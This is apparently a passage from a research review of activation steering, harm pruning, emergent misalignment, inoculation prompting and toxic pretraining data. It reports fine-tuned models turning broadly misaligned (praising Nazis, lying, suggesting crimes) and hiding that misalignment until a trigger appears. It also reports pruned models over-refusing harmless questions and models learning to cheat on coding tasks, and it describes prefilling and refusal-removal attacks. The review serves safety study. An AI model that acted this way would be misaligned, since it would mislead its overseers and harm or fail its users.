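Steering may fail because the direction is poor, even if the model encodes the concept well. Earlier analyses cited in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) suggest that the examples used to compute a vector often explain its success better than the choice of model does. A vector may also combine several concepts. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) computed an "unsafe" direction from very harmful answers and harmless ones, and found that it contained components related to refusal. Removing them changed the steered model's behavior. They also cite an earlier case in which a "happiness" vector made a model comply with harmful requests.

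A developer can avoid these problems by training the vector directly. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) froze the model's weights and trained one vector per layer to make the model reproduce a set of example answers. They added these vectors at every position for every input. They compared the result with three ways of extracting vectors from activations, including the difference of means, on nine behaviours and 18 models. The scores below measure how well new answers matched the target behaviour. For French and the pirate persona, a score of 0 means no change from the unsteered model.

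| Behaviour | Trained vectors | Best extracted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in bullet points | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Answering in French | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Answering as a pirate | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| Repeating the input | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Looking up a word in an invented table | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Average of all nine behaviours | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The score for French and the pirate persona favours the trained vectors because it measures overlap with reference answers from the same source as the training examples, and an answer can be full of pirate talk but use different words. But the trained vectors also did better on a separate test of 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, where another language model judged the answers. They scored 0.87 out of 2, compared with 0.21 for the best extracted direction. The extracted vectors scored above zero on 132 of the concepts and the trained ones on 435. So if a difference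 of means fails to steer a model towards a concept, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

For French and the pirate persona, the model itself generated the example answers, following a written instruction. It could already answer this way when instructed, and training found a vector with a similar effect to the instruction. This suggests a gap in the strict argument, because a developer who wants less toxic text could train a vector on polite answers, which a model trained mostly on polite text should be able to write. The vector might depend on a representation of politeness more than one of toxicity. In a later experiment, Gröger and colleagues included a few things to avoid, such as commas or a forbidden word, but they didn't try to make a model less toxic.

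### What a vector can add to a model

Gröger and colleagues also asked whether a trained vector can produce behaviour for which the model has no representation. They gave four models lists of made-up words and trained vectors to map each list to one of three answers according to a hidden rule. One rule depended on the first letter, another on the number of words and another on the number of vowels. Before training any vectors, they tested whether a linear probe could predict the right answer from the unmodified model's activations.

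For three of the six rules, including those based on the first letter and the number of words, the probe was right 77% to 100% of the time and the trained vectors 70% to 100%. For the other three, including the number of vowels, both stayed near the 33% expected from guessing. Across the 24 combinations of rule and model, no vector learned a rule that the probe had missed. LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a small trainable change to the weight matrices, did somewhat better than the vectors on vowels, with 55% against 37% in one model and 52% against 36% in another.

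Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the strict version, and it favours that version for fixed vectors, but the evidence is limited. The results cluster near perfect and near chance, so they show little about concepts that a model represents partially. Three of the six rules could not be learned with a fixed vector, but one of those was a set of random labels, which follows no rule. Counting vowels also requires the model to carry out a computation, while recognising an insult depends more on what it has read.

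A vector can still add some new content. The invented table from the previous comparison assigned an unrelated word to each letter of the alphabet, and no model could have learned it in pretraining. On larger tables, the trained vectors could store about 200 entries. But when Gröger and colleagues trained vectors on only 8 of the 26 letters, the model answered 28% of test prompts correctly for those letters and 0.1% for the others. The model could already recognise a letter and look up an entry, and the vectors supplied the entries. By analogy, a vector might teach a model to avoid a list of slurs it had never seen without teaching it to recognise slurs that weren't on the list.

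The same researchers followed OLMo-2-7B through pretraining. They tried to make it answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems, such as Thai, using a finished model's answers to 160 questions as examples. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA could make the model write in 40 to 42 of them, but a trained vector could do so for only 7 or 8. The part of LoRA's change that was the same for every input, which amounts to a fixed vector, worked for none when applied alone. After 105 billion tokens, that part alone worked for 37 to 40, and a trained vector worked for 38 to 41.

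For a time, then, developers could have changed this model's behaviour by fine-tuning but hardly at all with a fixed vector. In a separate series of checkpoints, the number of writing systems that a trained vector could make the model produce rose gradually, from 10 at 13 billion tokens to 29 at 42 billion and 39 at 84 billion. This fits the graded version better than a sharp division between models that have a concept and models that lack it. But the extra pretraining also improved the model generally, so we can't attribute the rise to the additional Thai text.

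### Steering by an outside score

A developer can also leave the judgement of what is toxic to another system. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, treat the language model as a box whose inputs they can adjust. They never look for a toxicity direction. Let X be the list of vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, and let Φ(X) be the toxicity score that Perspective API gives to the model's continuation. The method adds small random changes U₁, U₂ and so on to X, and compares the resulting scores:

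g = average over i of [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] · Uᵢ

The number μ sets the size of the changes. Suppose the original continuation scores 0.80 and μ is 0.1. If the change along U₁ lowers the score to 0.70 and the change along U₂ raises it to 0.85, the two slopes are −1 and 0.5, and g is −0.5U₁ + 0.25U₂. The method steps opposite to g, towards U₁ and away from U₂, and repeats this until the score falls below 0.5. The changes are so small that the tokens nearest the altered vectors are still those of the original prompt.

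They tested the method on GPT-2 Large with the 1,199 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* that Lee and colleagues had used, and had the model complete each prompt three times. One alternative they tested, RAD, also relies on an outside assessment of toxicity. A separately trained model scores possible continuations, and the decoder favours the less toxic ones.

| Method | Mean toxicity | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
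|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.495 | 63.9% | 4.13 |
| RAD, weakest setting shown | 0.157 | 12.0% | 5.50 |
| RAD, strongest setting shown | 0.102 | 4.6% | 7.21 |
| Adjusting the prompt vectors | 0.122 | 0.3% | 5.53 |

The fall to 0.3% is less remarkable because the method and the evaluation use the same test. The method keeps going until Perspective scores a continuation below 0.5, and the evaluation counts a continuation as toxic if Perspective scores it above 0.5. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore repeated the evaluation with another classifier, Detoxify, and again found less toxicity than with the alternatives at similar perplexity. The method is slow, taking up to about 9 seconds where RAD takes about 1. The main tests used short continuations with little randomness in the choice of words. Perspective is about to close, so anyone using the method will need a different scorer.

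In this case, Perspective supplies the information about what is toxic, and this guides the search. The language model must be able to write a milder continuation, and its output must respond to small changes in the prompt vectors. The procedure doesn't require the model to have an internal representation of toxicity. GPT-2 and the three newer models in the study may have had one anyway, since they learned from ordinary web text. The changed prompt vectors may even have worked by moving later activations along a toxicity direction, which the researchers didn't need to check.

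This method also makes the boundary of the strict claim less clear. The prompt vectors are the residual stream before the first layer, so changing them is a kind of activation steering, with a new direction for each prompt. The same search might work on a model that had learned only which words follow which. But possibly, as a defender of the strict version could argue, it succeeds only because the model already separates toxic from harmless continuations internally.

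A small classifier outside the language model still has to be trained on labelled examples of toxic text, but those examples can be kept out of the language model's pretraining data. So even if steering needs a representation of toxicity somewhere, that representation could be in a different network.

### Directions from other models

A direction can come from other language models too. Two models usually have different numbers of dimensions, and even when the numbers match, the same coordinate means different things in each. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, translate between models with the help of 300 reference prompts from standard benchmarks, which they call anchors:

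1. Run the anchors through every model and record the activations.
2. In each source model, compute a difference of means for a behaviour, such as refusal, from labelled examples.
3. Describe that direction by its cosine similarity to each anchor's activation, which gives a list of 300 numbers.
4. Average the lists from the source models.
5. In the target model, add up the anchors' activations, using the averaged numbers as weights.

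Suppose there are only two anchors, the averaged list is (0.2, 0.9), and the target model's activations for the anchors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The new direction is 0.2 × (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.74, 0.72). The weights come from the other models, but the vectors they multiply are the target's own activations.

Kim and Han compared directions for ten behaviours in five families of chat models. Among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, directions for the same behaviour had an average cosine similarity of 0.79, while Gemma's similarity to the other four averaged 0.19. They then steered Mistral with directions from the other four families. The refusal rate was 22 percentage points higher under the strongest push towards refusal than under the strongest push away from it on prompts like those used to find the direction, and 43 and 46 points higher on two other sets. Random vectors had little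 effect. Sentiment and emotion also moved as intended, but directions for gender and race bias had irregular effects, as did Mistral's own.

The translation requires no labelled examples from the target model. However, Kim and Han chose the layer in each model by how well its directions agreed with those of the other families, which seems to require labelled examples from every model, including the target. The result also depends on the target's encoding more than the word "transfer" suggests. If Mistral responded to harmful and harmless requests in the same way, it is unclear why a weighted sum of its activations on benchmark prompts would produce refusals. The method's success suggests that four of these families arrange such behaviours similarly, which is unsurprising for chat models that had all learned to refuse. Likewise, Billa found that A_lin in the small Qwen-1.5B predicted steering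 in Llama-8B with a correlation of 0.85.

### The missing test

The strict version fits the available evidence reasonably well for a fixed vector added to the activations, as long as "representation" includes the parts a model can combine to produce the behaviour. It is much too strong as a claim about every way of controlling a model. A search guided by an outside score doesn't require a toxicity direction, and LoRA could get a model to produce Thai and other scripts at a stage when a fixed vector mostly couldn't.

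None of these models lacked a harmful concept, so the results can't show how far this extends to toxicity or deception. A proper test would compare two models that differ only in whether toxic text was removed from their pretraining data. Researchers would first check that toxicity probes on the filtered model do no better than probes trained on a control task with random labels. They would then try steering both models with a difference of means, a trained vector, a direction from the unfiltered model and an outside score, using random vectors of the same size for comparison.

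If the outside score worked on the filtered model and activation steering did not, that would be good evidence that activation steering needs a representation of the concept. If a vector trained on polite answers also worked on unfamiliar insults, that would be evidence against the strict version, even for activation steering. The test would be hardest to interpret if the filtered model rarely wrote anything toxic, because there would be little to steer away from. Researchers would then have to provoke it with toxic prompts and check whether it copied their tone.

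## Whether recognising harm can be separated from producing it

A representation that lets developers steer a model away from harm might also make the model better at doing harm. A network that can tell a phishing email from an honest one has presumably learned a good deal about how to write a phishing email. If learning to recognise harm always meant learning to produce it, exposure to harmful text would make a model both easier to steer and more dangerous.

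### Deleting the weights behind harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues tried to take away a model's ability to write harmful answers while leaving its other abilities in place. They disabled refusal in three chat models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B) and collected each model's answers to 412 harmful requests. Then they scored every weight w on those answers:

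score(w) = w × ∂L/∂w

L is the loss on the harmful answer, and the gradient ∂L/∂w measures how fast L rises as the weight w increases. Setting w to zero changes the loss by about −score(w). For example, a weight of 0.2 with a gradient of −0.5 has a score of 0.2 × −0.5 = −0.1, so deleting it would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. The weights with the most negative scores therefore contribute most to harmful answers.

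Some of these weights also matter for harmless tasks, so the researchers scored all weights again on 412 ordinary instructions, this time ignoring the sign of the score, and spared those with the largest scores. They set the remaining candidates to zero. This removed 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights in Llama.

The effect was measured with StrongREJECT, a classifier that scores from 0 to 1 how far an answer complies with a harmful request and gives specific, usable information. Prefilling, a common attack, supplies the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. Under this attack, pruning reduced Llama's score from 0.55 to 0.04. In a separate test that combined prefilling with the removal of refusal, the score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35, so the model kept much of its ability to produce harmful answers. Deleting random weights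 of similar size from the same parts of the network had almost no effect.

The pruned models kept most of their general ability but became overcautious. Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about money, up from 2%. Fine-tuning on just 30 harmful examples restored much of the lost ability to give harmful answers, so the pruning had blocked those answers without erasing the knowledge behind them.

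Orgad and colleagues then checked whether different harms depend on the same weights. They scored weights on one type of request, such as requests for malware, leaving out any that also belonged to the type they would test. Pruning the malware weights also substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. If harms share weights to this extent, filtering one kind of harmful text out of pretraining may not stop the shared part from forming, although this experiment did not test that.

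To check whether this procedure can isolate any ability it targets, the researchers also applied it to the weights that support answers to trivia questions. Trivia accuracy and the ability to give harmful answers fell roughly in proportion, so factual recall was not separable in the same way. But factual recall is a very broad ability, and a narrower one, such as writing limericks, would have been a closer comparison.

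### What the pruned models still recognised

The researchers also asked the models whether requests were harmful, and why. The table gives results with prefilling, before and after pruning.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Harmful requests classified as harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests classified as harmless | 98% → 68% | 100% → 88% |
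| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |

Pruning weakened the models' ability to recognise harm far less than their ability to produce it, but recognition still got worse, and Llama now classified about a third of harmless requests as harmful. The results in the table also depend on prefilling. Without it, the pruned models refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful, and Qwen also refused 91% of the yes-or-no questions. The information was still in the network, but an ordinary user would rarely have been able to get it.

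A model can also keep producing harmful content after it has mostly stopped recognising it. When the researchers removed refusal from Qwen with a more aggressive method, it readily gave harmful answers but classified only 18% of harmful requests as harmful. When asked why a request about pirating software was harmful, it gave the ambiguity of the phrase "pirate software" as the reason.

Another result offers some evidence that understanding harm restrains a model. Pruning the weights that Qwen used to explain harm raised its harmfulness score under prefilling from 0.17 to 0.51, perhaps because some of those weights also contribute to refusal. The same pruning mostly made Llama's answers incoherent, so the effect may not generalise.

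### When harmful behaviour becomes separable

The developers of OLMo-3-7B released checkpoints from successive stages of its training, so Orgad and colleagues could see when the separation appears. At each checkpoint they pruned increasing numbers of weights and recorded the largest drop in harmfulness they could achieve without trivia accuracy falling by more than ten percentage points. All the tests used prefilling.

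| Checkpoint | Fall in harmfulness | Fall with refusal also removed |
|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 47% | not tested |
| Mid-training | 55% | not tested |
| Long-context training | 78% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| Preference optimisation (DPO) | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning reduced harmful answers mainly by making the model refuse more. From the DPO stage onwards, but not before, it also disabled harmful answers in a model that could no longer refuse. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had learned to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, harmful answers fell by only 40% with refusal removed. The pretrained Qwen models appear to be an exception, since their harmful answers fell by 95% or more under prefilling alone. They refused 40% to 48% of harmful requests before pruning, so their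 pretraining text probably included examples of refusal.

This weakens the case that control comes from exposure to harmful text. The base version of OLMo had already been trained on whatever harmful text its corpus contained, yet its harmful behaviour was still largely entangled with its other abilities. Most of the separation seems to have come from post-training. But each later checkpoint had also been trained for longer, and Orgad and colleagues note that only a controlled experiment could isolate the cause. They also had no model pretrained on filtered text, so post-training may produce this separation only in models already exposed to enough harmful text.

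Model size also matters. In the Qwen family, harmful behaviour was inseparable at 1.5 billion parameters, separable with a considerable trade-off at 7 billion, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion. The models in the 4chan experiment had about a billion parameters, so they may have been too small to show this separation.

### Emergent misalignment

Stored representations of harm can also become active unintentionally. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). This spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct is called emergent misalignment.

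In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. The effect also appeared in models that had never had safety training.

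To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder:

1. Train the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text, which yields 2.1 million features.
2. Measure each feature's average activation on 44 test questions before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and keep the 1,000 features that rose most.
3. Steer with each of these, and keep the ten that most strongly control misalignment while at most 10% of answers become incoherent.
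4. Read the texts that activate those ten features most strongly.

The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to role-play jailbreaks. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it caused misalignment, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed misalignment. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

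Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, some of them malicious. A malicious character is more likely to write insecure code, so strengthening that character lowers the loss when the model is fine-tuned on such code. This also makes the character's other behaviour more likely. If this is right, exposure to harmful text is risky, because the model learns malicious characters that a small amount of bad training data can bring out.

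The same feature also helped detect the problem. Its activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, before the model gave any misaligned answers to the test questions. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The misalignment was also easy to reverse, at least on these questions. Fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code lowered the misalignment score to 0.1%.

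*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found similar features in four open models and searched a public corpus for the documents that best matched them. Stories about villains, domination and harmful agency recurred among the matches. The corpus was a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data, and matching documents to a feature does not show that removing those documents would prevent emergent misalignment.

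The evidence closest to such a test gives little support for filtering. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models pretrained on different data, including one whose data had been filtered. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets, and none of the pretraining conditions was consistently better than the others. However, the filter targeted writing about AI, so the filtered model had presumably still been trained on many descriptions of harmful human behaviour.

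### Is there a general evil persona?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation. They argue that misalignment spreads to questions that resemble the training data, as ordinary learning does. They measured how far each of 822 questions from real chats was from the average fine-tuning prompt in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, nearer questions drew more harmful answers, with a rank correlation between distance and harmfulness that averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This somewhat overstates the relationship, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best layer for each combination.

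The format of the training data also mattered. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice were similar (average cosine 0.77), but the medical direction was almost unrelated to the one from insecure code (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model instead raised its misalignment to 15.3%, so a developer who assumed that all misalignment shares one direction could have made the model worse.

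Li, Dai and colleagues also instructed unmodified models to be evil and found no consistent link between distance and harmfulness. They conclude that emergent misalignment differs from switching to an evil persona. The correlation for the instructed models averaged −0.08, but it was −0.66 in Olmo and +0.69 in Gemma, so the contrast with emergent misalignment is less clear than it first appears. The result is also compatible with persona features that become active only in some contexts. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to represent different characters.

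The pruning experiments fit a middle position. Orgad and colleagues found weights that contribute to emergent misalignment and deleted them before fine-tuning. The models still learned to give the narrow bad advice, but the misalignment spread less to other topics, often even when the weights had been identified using a different dataset. All three datasets consisted of advice, the format in which Li, Dai and colleagues found similar directions. Pruning the weights for harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally. Complying with a request for malware and turning malicious after training on bad advice therefore seem to depend largely on different weights.

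Misalignment can also remain hidden until a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. But a model trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when asked to format them as a Python string. Such cues still brought out misalignment in models that had trained on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code. OpenAI's quick repair with 120 examples may therefore have been less complete than it appeared on the test questions.

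### Supplying the bad trait during fine-tuning

Two methods use a model's representation of a bad trait to keep fine-tuning from strengthening that trait. Both supply the trait artificially during training and remove it afterwards.

Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering in 2025. It steers a model during fine-tuning with a persona vector, which is the difference between the model's mean activations on answers that show a trait and on answers that show its opposite. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by steering one layer along an "evil" vector throughout fine-tuning.

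Pushing a model towards evil during training can keep it good. Suppose fitting the bad training answers requires a reading of 3 along the evil direction, and the model's own reading is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would raise that reading to 3. If the developer adds 2 during training, the total is already 3, so the model's own reading stays at 1. If the developer adds 3, the total is 4, and training lowers the model's own reading to 0.

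Inoculation prompting uses a written instruction to elicit the trait during training. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example and left it out when they tested the model. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. They propose a similar explanation, that the instruction already makes bad answers likely, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

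Grant and colleagues compared the two methods at strengths that interfered about equally with learning a harmless habit, writing in capital letters. A language model rated how evil the answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil score after moderately evil data | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Evil score after intensely evil data | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
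| Use of capitals learned from evil data in capitals | 99.4% | 50.8% | 54.8% |

Stronger settings blocked nearly all the evil behaviour but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals. The methods differed more when the model was already evil. After further training on intensely evil data, preventative steering left the score 61 points lower than training without a defence, while inoculation left it only 0.7 points lower. Inoculation works better with a single fixed prompt than with the three alternating prompts used here, but even then it removed much less of an existing trait.

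The protection depended on the choice of vector. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the evil behaviour in place, and a vector for flattery left 95%. Measurements of the training signal partly confirm the explanation in terms of readings. Without a defence, training pushed activations further along the evil direction. Preventative steering reversed that push, and inoculation brought it close to zero. But when the researchers removed the part of the signal along the evil direction, preventative steering still gave some protection and inoculation worked as well as before, so something else must contribute to the protection.

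### What inoculation requires and what it leaves behind

If inoculation depends on what a model has already learned about a trait, it should fail when the model cannot connect the prompt with the trait. Tan and colleagues tested this with an invented association. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to associate "You are Bob" with answers in Spanish and "You are Alice" with answers in capitals. When they then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish, with "You are Bob" in front of the training examples, the model learned to use capitals but largely did not learn to answer in Spanish. The same sentence had no such effect on a model that had not learned the association between Bob and Spanish. "You are Alice" worked less well, although the model had learned that association too.

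This is some of the best evidence that prior learning about a trait can help developers suppress it. But the learning took only a brief round of fine-tuning, so the result doesn't support putting large amounts of harmful text into pretraining.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to toxicity in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained Qwen-2-7B on 24,000 Reddit replies chosen for being both persuasive and toxic, and added instructions such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response". Four of the five instructions they tried led to less harassment at test time than ordinary training followed by a request to be polite. The inoculated model was also less abusive when someone asked it to be mean.

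Across four experiments, prompts that drew more of the bad behaviour from the original model also tended to inoculate better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In a test of cheating on programming tasks, however, none of the prompts made the original Qwen-2 model cheat, but they still reduced the cheating it learned from the training data. Inoculation may therefore work even when a model can't act on the instruction, though the model may still need some grasp of what the instruction means.

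The method is sensitive to wording. Telling a model to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct reduced flattery, but telling it to "respond" that way worked much less well. Wichers and colleagues also found that inoculation made two of the six models they tested more willing to misbehave on request.

Inoculated behaviour can also come back. Tan and colleagues found that the harmless prompt "You write secure code" could bring out broad misalignment in a model inoculated against it. Dubiński and colleagues found the same with prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt but had the opposite meaning, though the effect was weaker when the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaced the usual instruction with an invented word the model had learned in an earlier training stage. Every test prompt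 containing the word increased misalignment, and negating the prompt often failed to prevent this.

These triggers are partly predictable from the model's activations. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt revives the suppressed behaviour more strongly when the activations it produces are closer to those produced by the inoculation prompt, and that this similarity predicts the effect better than the text alone. Developers could use this similarity to choose which prompts to test before release, since ordinary questions may miss the behaviour.

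## Adding toxic text to pretraining

The 4chan experiment is the most direct test of the graded version. Li and colleagues pretrained copies of one network with different amounts of toxic text, then steered each copy. They built on an earlier study of toxicity filters, which involved no steering but found that filtering has a drawback.

### What toxicity filters take away

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 language models with 1.5 billion weights each on different versions of two corpora, C4 and the Pile. For the toxicity experiments, they scored every document's toxicity with Perspective and removed those above a threshold. They also tried an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents. They measured how toxic each model's output was and how well each model detected toxic text after fine-tuning on labelled examples.

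| Documents removed from C4 | Corpus kept | Change in toxic output | Change in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Any word from a list of obscenities | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% |

Compared with training on the whole corpus, the strictest filter halved toxic output and weakened toxicity detection, while the inverse filter increased toxic output and improved detection. Toxic output is averaged over three measures, and detection over four tests.

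Detection worsened more on some test sets than on others. On ToxiGen the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. Most of the decline came from two adversarial sets of hate speech, where scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. Fine-tuning every model on the detection task probably hid part of the difference, because it also trained the filtered models to recognize toxic text. Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, so the smallest changes in the table may be due to chance.

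The strictest filter removed 39% of the corpus, and training on less text could make a model worse at any task, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A different filter, which kept pages resembling Wikipedia and books, improved detection even when it removed more than half of C4. Longpre and colleagues recommended that developers prioritize detection during pretraining and use later methods to reduce toxic output. They didn't test whether those methods work better on a model that has read more toxic text.

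### The 4chan experiment

Li and colleagues tested this with Olmo-1B, an open model. Every training run included the same set of about 20 billion tokens from C4. They varied the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained two models on each mixture with different random seeds. The posts come from a published scrape of 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, /pol/, which *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes as notorious for racist, sexist and often obscene remarks.

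Li and colleagues treat C4 as almost free of toxic text and 4chan as almost entirely toxic. The first assumption is doubtful because the original C4 was filtered with the list of obscenities in the last row of the table above, and that filter lowered toxic output only about half as much as the strictest classifier filter did. A good deal of toxic text must therefore get past the list, so the experiment compares a little exposure to toxic text with a lot.

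Before any steering, the 4chan posts made the model more toxic, as expected. With 10% of them in the mixture, the toxicity score rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on ToxiGen prompts and from 31.2 to 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts. The model also got steadily better at classifying ToxiGen statements as toxic or non-toxic, in line with the earlier filter results.

Adding 4chan posts hardly changed general ability. In models trained on equal numbers of tokens, accuracy on MMLU rose from 31.2% without 4chan posts to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. Guessing gives 25%, so all of these models did only slightly better than chance. The average over eight other tests stayed between 51% and 52%.

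### A small gain in probe accuracy

Li and colleagues tested whether the 4chan posts had improved the model's representation of toxicity. They trained a probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads, using four fifths of a set of 8,960 human-rated ToxiGen statements, and tested it on the rest. Average accuracy was higher in the model with 25% 4chan posts than in the one with none, by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

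The average gain of about one point is small, but the exposed model had more heads at the top of the probe accuracy range. That matters more for steering than the average does, because inference-time intervention (ITI) changes only the heads with the most accurate probes.

It's less clear how well the result would hold for other training runs. Li and colleagues don't specify which statistical test they used. If the test treated each head as a separate observation, the confidence interval reflects variation among heads within two trained networks, but not how much the accuracy would change if someone trained both networks again.

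They also probed only the models trained on 0% and 25% toxic text, although steering worked best at 10% and got worse beyond that. If a better representation were all that mattered, models trained on more than 10% should have been at least as easy to steer. Either probe accuracy also peaks near 10%, or the model's stronger tendency to produce toxic text eventually outweighs the better representation. Probing the models in between would help distinguish these explanations.

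In another check, Li and colleagues trained probes on online comments and listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the model trained only on C4 and about 11 for the one also trained on toxic text. The second list contains "stupid" and "worst". It also contains "Jew" and "Jews", which aren't abusive in themselves but name a frequent target of abuse. The C4 model's list similarly contains "Gay". Both directions may therefore partly encode whom toxic comments are about.

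### Steering compared at equal loss

Li and colleagues then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. For ITI, they always changed 30 heads and tried three strengths. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one whose training data included 10% 4chan posts. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | ToxiGen, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | Loss, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
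|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak ITI | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium ITI | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong ITI | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

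In the ITI rows, the exposed model does far better than the C4 model on both tests at the same nominal strength, but steering also damages it more. Strong steering raised the exposed model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which lowered the geometric mean probability of the correct next token from 7.3% to 4.0%. It raised the C4 model's loss only to 2.88. One possible reason is that ITI multiplies each push by the natural spread of a head's activations. If toxic training text makes the activations vary more along the toxicity direction, the exposed model gets a larger push at the same setting.

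A fairer comparison uses settings with similar loss, such as medium steering of the exposed model (2.85) and strong steering of the C4 model (2.88). On ToxiGen, the exposed model is much less toxic, scoring 8.2 against 19.8. On RealToxicityPrompts, the two are about level, with the C4 model slightly less toxic at 13.3 against 14.3.

With weaker steering, the exposed model did better on both benchmarks. At a loss of 2.65, it scored 16.3 on ToxiGen and 20.1 on RealToxicityPrompts. Interpolating between the weak and medium settings puts the C4 model at about 34.5 and 23.9 for the same loss. Exposure therefore gave a large advantage on ToxiGen at both loss levels. On RealToxicityPrompts, it gave a modest advantage under weak steering, which disappeared under stronger steering.

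### Why the two tests disagree

Li and colleagues took 3,000 of their test prompts from ToxiGen, which also supplied the statements for the probes and apparently for the steering directions. They don't say in the main text or the appendix that the prompts are separate from those statements. About 98 of the prompts would also be among the 8,960 statements used for the probes if they were drawn at random from all 274,186 in ToxiGen, and all 3,000 would be if they were drawn only from the rated statements.

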